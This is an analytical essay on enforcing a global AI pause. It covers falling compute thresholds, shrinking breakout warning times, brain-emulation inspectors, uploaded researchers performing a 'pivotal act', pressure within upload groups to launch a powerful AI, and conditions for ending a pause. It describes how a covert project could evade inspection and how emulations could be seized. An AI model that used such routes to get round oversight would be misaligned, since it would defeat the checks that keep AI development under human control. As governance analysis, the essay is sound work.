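| Yearly fall in operations needed | Fall after 5 years | Time for 16 H100s | Fall after 10 years | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32-fold | 23 days | 1,024-fold | 17 hours |
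| Threefold | 243-fold | 3 days | 59,049-fold | 18 minutes |
| Tenfold | 100,000-fold | 10 minutes | 10 billion-fold | Less than a hundredth of a second |

The last figure is absurd, so the tenfold trend surely cannot continue for a decade. But even the twofold trend would eventually force inspectors to look for single chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

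Nobody has measured how much a research ban would slow this progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counted how many known innovations researchers could still have discovered under various limits on computing power, and concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is more favorable to a pause. In its model, researchers need computing power for experiments, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model assumes this dependence, and also assumes that software alone cannot produce runaway improvement.

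There are reasons to expect a ban to help. Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data, and much of the rest from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Developers under a fixed limit could not get the gains that come from larger runs. They could keep learning from old models, but would have no new, stronger ones.

If a ban cut progress by four-fifths, ten years would bring as much as two years do now. The operations needed would fall ninefold at the threefold rate and a hundredfold at the tenfold rate, and 16 H100s would reach the lowered limit in 80 days or one week, respectively. One secret discovery could use up most of that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, worth about two years of ordinary progress. Epoch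 AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that hardware is improving too, with AI chip performance per dollar growing by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, it would be 54 times greater after ten years unless the treaty also stopped hardware progress.

### A shrinking warning time

Enforcers don't need to make cheating impossible if they can respond before it succeeds. *AI breakout time* therefore proposes basing the limit on how long a skilled team would take to break out of the pause and reach a dangerous ability, rather than on a fixed number of operations.

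Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how the warning time shrinks during a pause. In his example, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so if the follower starts cheating two years later, it needs only 5.7 months. As the warning time shrinks, each side has to spend more on monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Inspectors who cost $16 million a year each would therefore make a pause harder to sustain.

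Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they are somewhat pessimistic. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it has grown about ninefold by the time his agreement fails. At the recent growth rate of 2.5 to 3 times a year, that growth would take two to two and a half years. Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

### The hardware that the police would need

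An emulation force would make this problem worse. If each emulated officer needs about 1,000 H100s, one officer's chips could exceed MIRI's training limit in 12 days. The hardware for a force using 10^22 operations per second could exceed it in 100 seconds. To leave the pause, a host government would only have to take over the buildings and change the software.

It could also take the officers. A copied saved state would give a covert project a skilled worker who knew how inspectors catch such projects, and the project could make as many copies as its hardware allowed. Barnett points out that the owners of a dangerous AI model may have no way to prove to other states that they have deleted every copy. The same would be true of a saved state.

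Freezing the world's supply of chips would keep the warning time in Gan's model from running out, but it would also stop the force from growing. If the supply weren't frozen and emulations also did ordinary work, the economy might grow extremely fast. Hanson has suggested that an emulation economy could double about every month. If computing power grew at that rate, it would increase ninefold in just over three months, and the warning time would run out by then or sooner.

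Chips that could run emulations but were bad at training AI might reduce the danger. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* thought that chips with memory beside the processors might make emulations about ten times cheaper. But the brain's wiring is irregular, and a mistake in copying it into hardware would mean redesigning the chip. Governments could also keep the force small. A few hundred inspectors would add little to the world's dangerous hardware, but they could not police the world by themselves.

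### Fifty researchers who police nobody

Emulations could also use their speed to win the AI race instead of stopping it. In the standard example of a pivotal act, designers build an AI but keep it from modelling human minds in detail. The AI builds microscopic machines, which make a brain scanner and the computers to run the emulations. The operators then upload fifty human researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers work on making AI safe and leave other laboratories running. They have time to check their work, while their rivals have to rush.

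At 10,000 times human speed, a century of thinking takes 3.65 days. The example of uploaded researchers counts as pivotal even though they might fail, because nobody else has any uploads and the researchers have changed what decides the outcome. The example isn't much help to anyone who wants to avoid advanced AI altogether, since it begins with an AI that can design molecular machines.

Outpacing rivals takes much less power over other people than enforcing a pause does. The fifty need a data centre and enough secrecy to keep others from stealing their results, but they don't need to inspect foreign laboratories or overrule a nuclear-armed state. However, they don't control their deadline. If they finish a week after a rival builds a dangerous superintelligence, their work is useless. They also need somebody to adopt their answer. One commenter on the dialogue noted that not building strong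 AI is already a completely effective safety strategy, and the world isn't following it. He saw no reason to expect everyone to follow the uploads' advice either.

Another commenter hoped that uploads could protect people directly by being smarter and faster than any hostile AI. That advantage seems unlikely to last. If a detailed emulation uses a thousand times the computing power its useful thinking requires, an efficient AI could think a thousand times faster on the same chips.

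Most emulations could help maintain a pause while a few work on the problem that made it necessary. With enough computing power for 10,000 emulations at human speed, ten researchers could run at 500 times that speed alongside 5,000 inspectors at normal speed. Each researcher would do a century of thinking in 73 days. A few fast researchers might also be more useful than many slow ones. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, which argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

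The pause would still have to last much longer than 73 days, because researchers cannot test every idea by thinking about it. If a tenth of that century were spent training and observing AI systems, those experiments would take ten years. Researchers could run some of them at the same time, but a strict pause would forbid the most informative ones, which would use systems more capable than those that already exist.

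### Would a century of thinking be enough?

People who discussed davidad's plan disagreed about whether uploaded researchers could make any progress if, as he expected, they could not form new memories. One participant imagined uploading an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist just before the exam, and guessed that the upload would do about as well as the person. Someone replied that most of the learning happened during months of practice beforehand. An upload of the physicist Edward Witten that could not learn might know a great deal of string theory, but it could not build one new idea on another and write groundbreaking papers.

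davidad thought such uploads might still be useful if "factored cognition" works, meaning that people can divide any hard problem into small pieces and solve each without remembering the others. He was very unsure whether it does. He added that even uploads with working memories would not, in his view, save the world, and that this was partly why he was no longer pursuing the project.

The other dispute assumes that the uploads can learn. One commenter expected a community of unenhanced researchers to solve alignment in a hundred years, if a solution exists. Another guessed that they would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone when the hundred years were up. Others asked, without getting an answer, whether this assumed that somebody would have to build AGI at that point, and whether choosing only the most careful tenth of researchers would make a difference.

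Extra time helps only if researchers use it to get better at checking ideas as well as to produce more of them. Suppose that one proposed solution in 100 is correct, and that reviewers accept every correct one but also accept one wrong one in 20. If the researchers continue until a proposal passes, the chance that it is correct is only 17 percent. Searching longer makes it more likely that some proposal will pass, but the chance that it is correct stays the same. If the reviewers use the time to develop better tests and accept only one wrong proposal in 1,000, that chance rises to 91 percent.

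Gan optimistically assumes that each year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies the later danger from AI by about 0.36, so ten years would reduce it to less than a ten-thousandth of its original level. The pessimist in the comments would say that researchers can spend ten years becoming more confident in a mistake. This risk is greater for the fifty uploads, because people outside could not read their work fast enough to find the mistake.

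### Pressure from inside

Even if a force permanently removed every competing project, its own members might still have reasons to hurry. In a detailed scenario discussed online, researchers first enhance their own intelligence repeatedly, testing each new method on only a quarter of the group. They then build a limited AI that uploads them, holds off all rivals and keeps everyone sane. By majority vote, they can launch a far more powerful AI to shape the future, or remove the votes of members whose enhancement has gone wrong. They plan to spend a very long time choosing the more powerful AI's goals.

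Then the most recently enhanced members notice that their values have changed. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes. The newly enhanced members can keep their influence only by getting the group to launch the powerful AI soon, and they are probably its most persuasive members. They might argue that waiting is dangerous because the next enhancement could change somebody's values, which is true. The group might then launch an AI with a popular set of goals that nobody had properly examined.

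People who are good at building an AI with chosen goals may not be good at spotting flaws in those goals. For example, one well-known proposal would have an AI negotiate among idealised versions of everybody's wishes. Years later, somebody noticed that this process would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake.

This kind of pressure can arise without any enhancement or secret. Suppose launching the AI requires a two-thirds majority, and 70 percent of voters favour one set of goals for it. If their share falls by one percentage point a year, they have a little over three years to launch it before they lose that majority. If the voters are emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, and opinion changes at the same rate in subjective time, they have 29 hours. Outside governments might not learn of the dispute until it was over. Returning everyone to a saved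 state could undo the change in opinion, but the people who wanted to launch would have a strong reason to prevent the reset.

Readers of the scenario disagreed about whether shutting down every rival would count as a pivotal act. One said that an act must provide ample time to be pivotal. Another replied that the standard definition requires only a drastic increase in the chance of success, so the fifty researchers qualify even though they might fail. The second reader seems right about the definition, but the first had a good practical point, since a plan can greatly improve the odds and still leave very little time. A government considering an emulation force should ask for separate estimates of how long the force could hold off outsiders and how long its own members could be trusted to wait.

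### Ending it on purpose

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that would end once a specified goal was met. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. An AI pause needs a condition for ending, because its supporters usually want the benefits of advanced AI eventually. People have suggested at least four.

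| Condition | What might show that it had been met | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alignment | Years of successful tests and agreement among experts | A wrong solution may pass every test on weaker systems |
| Enhanced humans | Measured gains in reasoning and judgement | Greater ability need not bring better values |
| Solved philosophical questions | Lasting agreement after open debate | Nobody knows how long it would take, or how to recognise success |
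| Worldwide consent | Votes by governments or the public | One refusal could block it, or a majority could accept a bad plan |

Solved alignment is the most direct condition for ending the pause, since it concerns the danger itself. Scher and colleagues would look for a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, along with controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored AI project. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide, but expects governments to disagree with the council about which risks matter. He considers safety progress the most accurate kind of condition, but not the easiest to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe.

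Enhancing humans would only give the decision to better judges. A commenter on davidad's plan thought faster researchers would not be enough, but that uploading would also make it possible to upgrade them. Another replied that ordinary uploads could work out the upgrades themselves if they had a century. Either way, everyone else would have to trust people whose reasoning they could no longer follow, and a pause run by such people would be vulnerable to the internal pressure described above.

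Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, has long worried that AI could speed up technology without making people better at philosophy, including at working out what they ought to value. An AI that faithfully did what its owners wanted could then help them make an enormous mistake. Toby Ord has similarly argued for a long reflection before humanity takes ambitious, irreversible steps. These concerns are a sensible reason for caution, but a law that ended the pause only once such questions were settled could keep it going forever. Philosophers have disagreed about ethics for more than two thousand years, and forcing them to agree would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

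Consent addresses a different problem, which is who has the right to take the remaining risk. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement, quoted by Scher and colleagues, that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it was safe. Requiring every country to agree would be much stricter. If 190 countries each had an independent 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be only 15 percent. Consent also doesn't show whether the AI is safe, so it works better alongside a technical condition than in place of one.

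Finke recommends postponing the choice with a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. A country facing extraordinary events could leave with four months' notice, about how long the fastest-built leading data centre took to construct. These terms might persuade more governments to join, but they also mean the pause could end because negotiations had failed. Scher and colleagues think five years might be too short and want an agreement that could last for decades.

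Governments would be unwise to lift the limit all at once. If the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold a year during a five-year pause, developers would end it with almost 100 times as many, and some people fear that AI would then jump ahead suddenly. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for earlier cases of such a jump and found none, though few technologies have ever been halted worldwide while their main input kept getting cheaper. Finke favors raising the limit in steps, which would give people a chance to stop if something went wrong. The inspectors would have to keep working throughout, and any emulations among them would remain in service for years after the pause officially ended.
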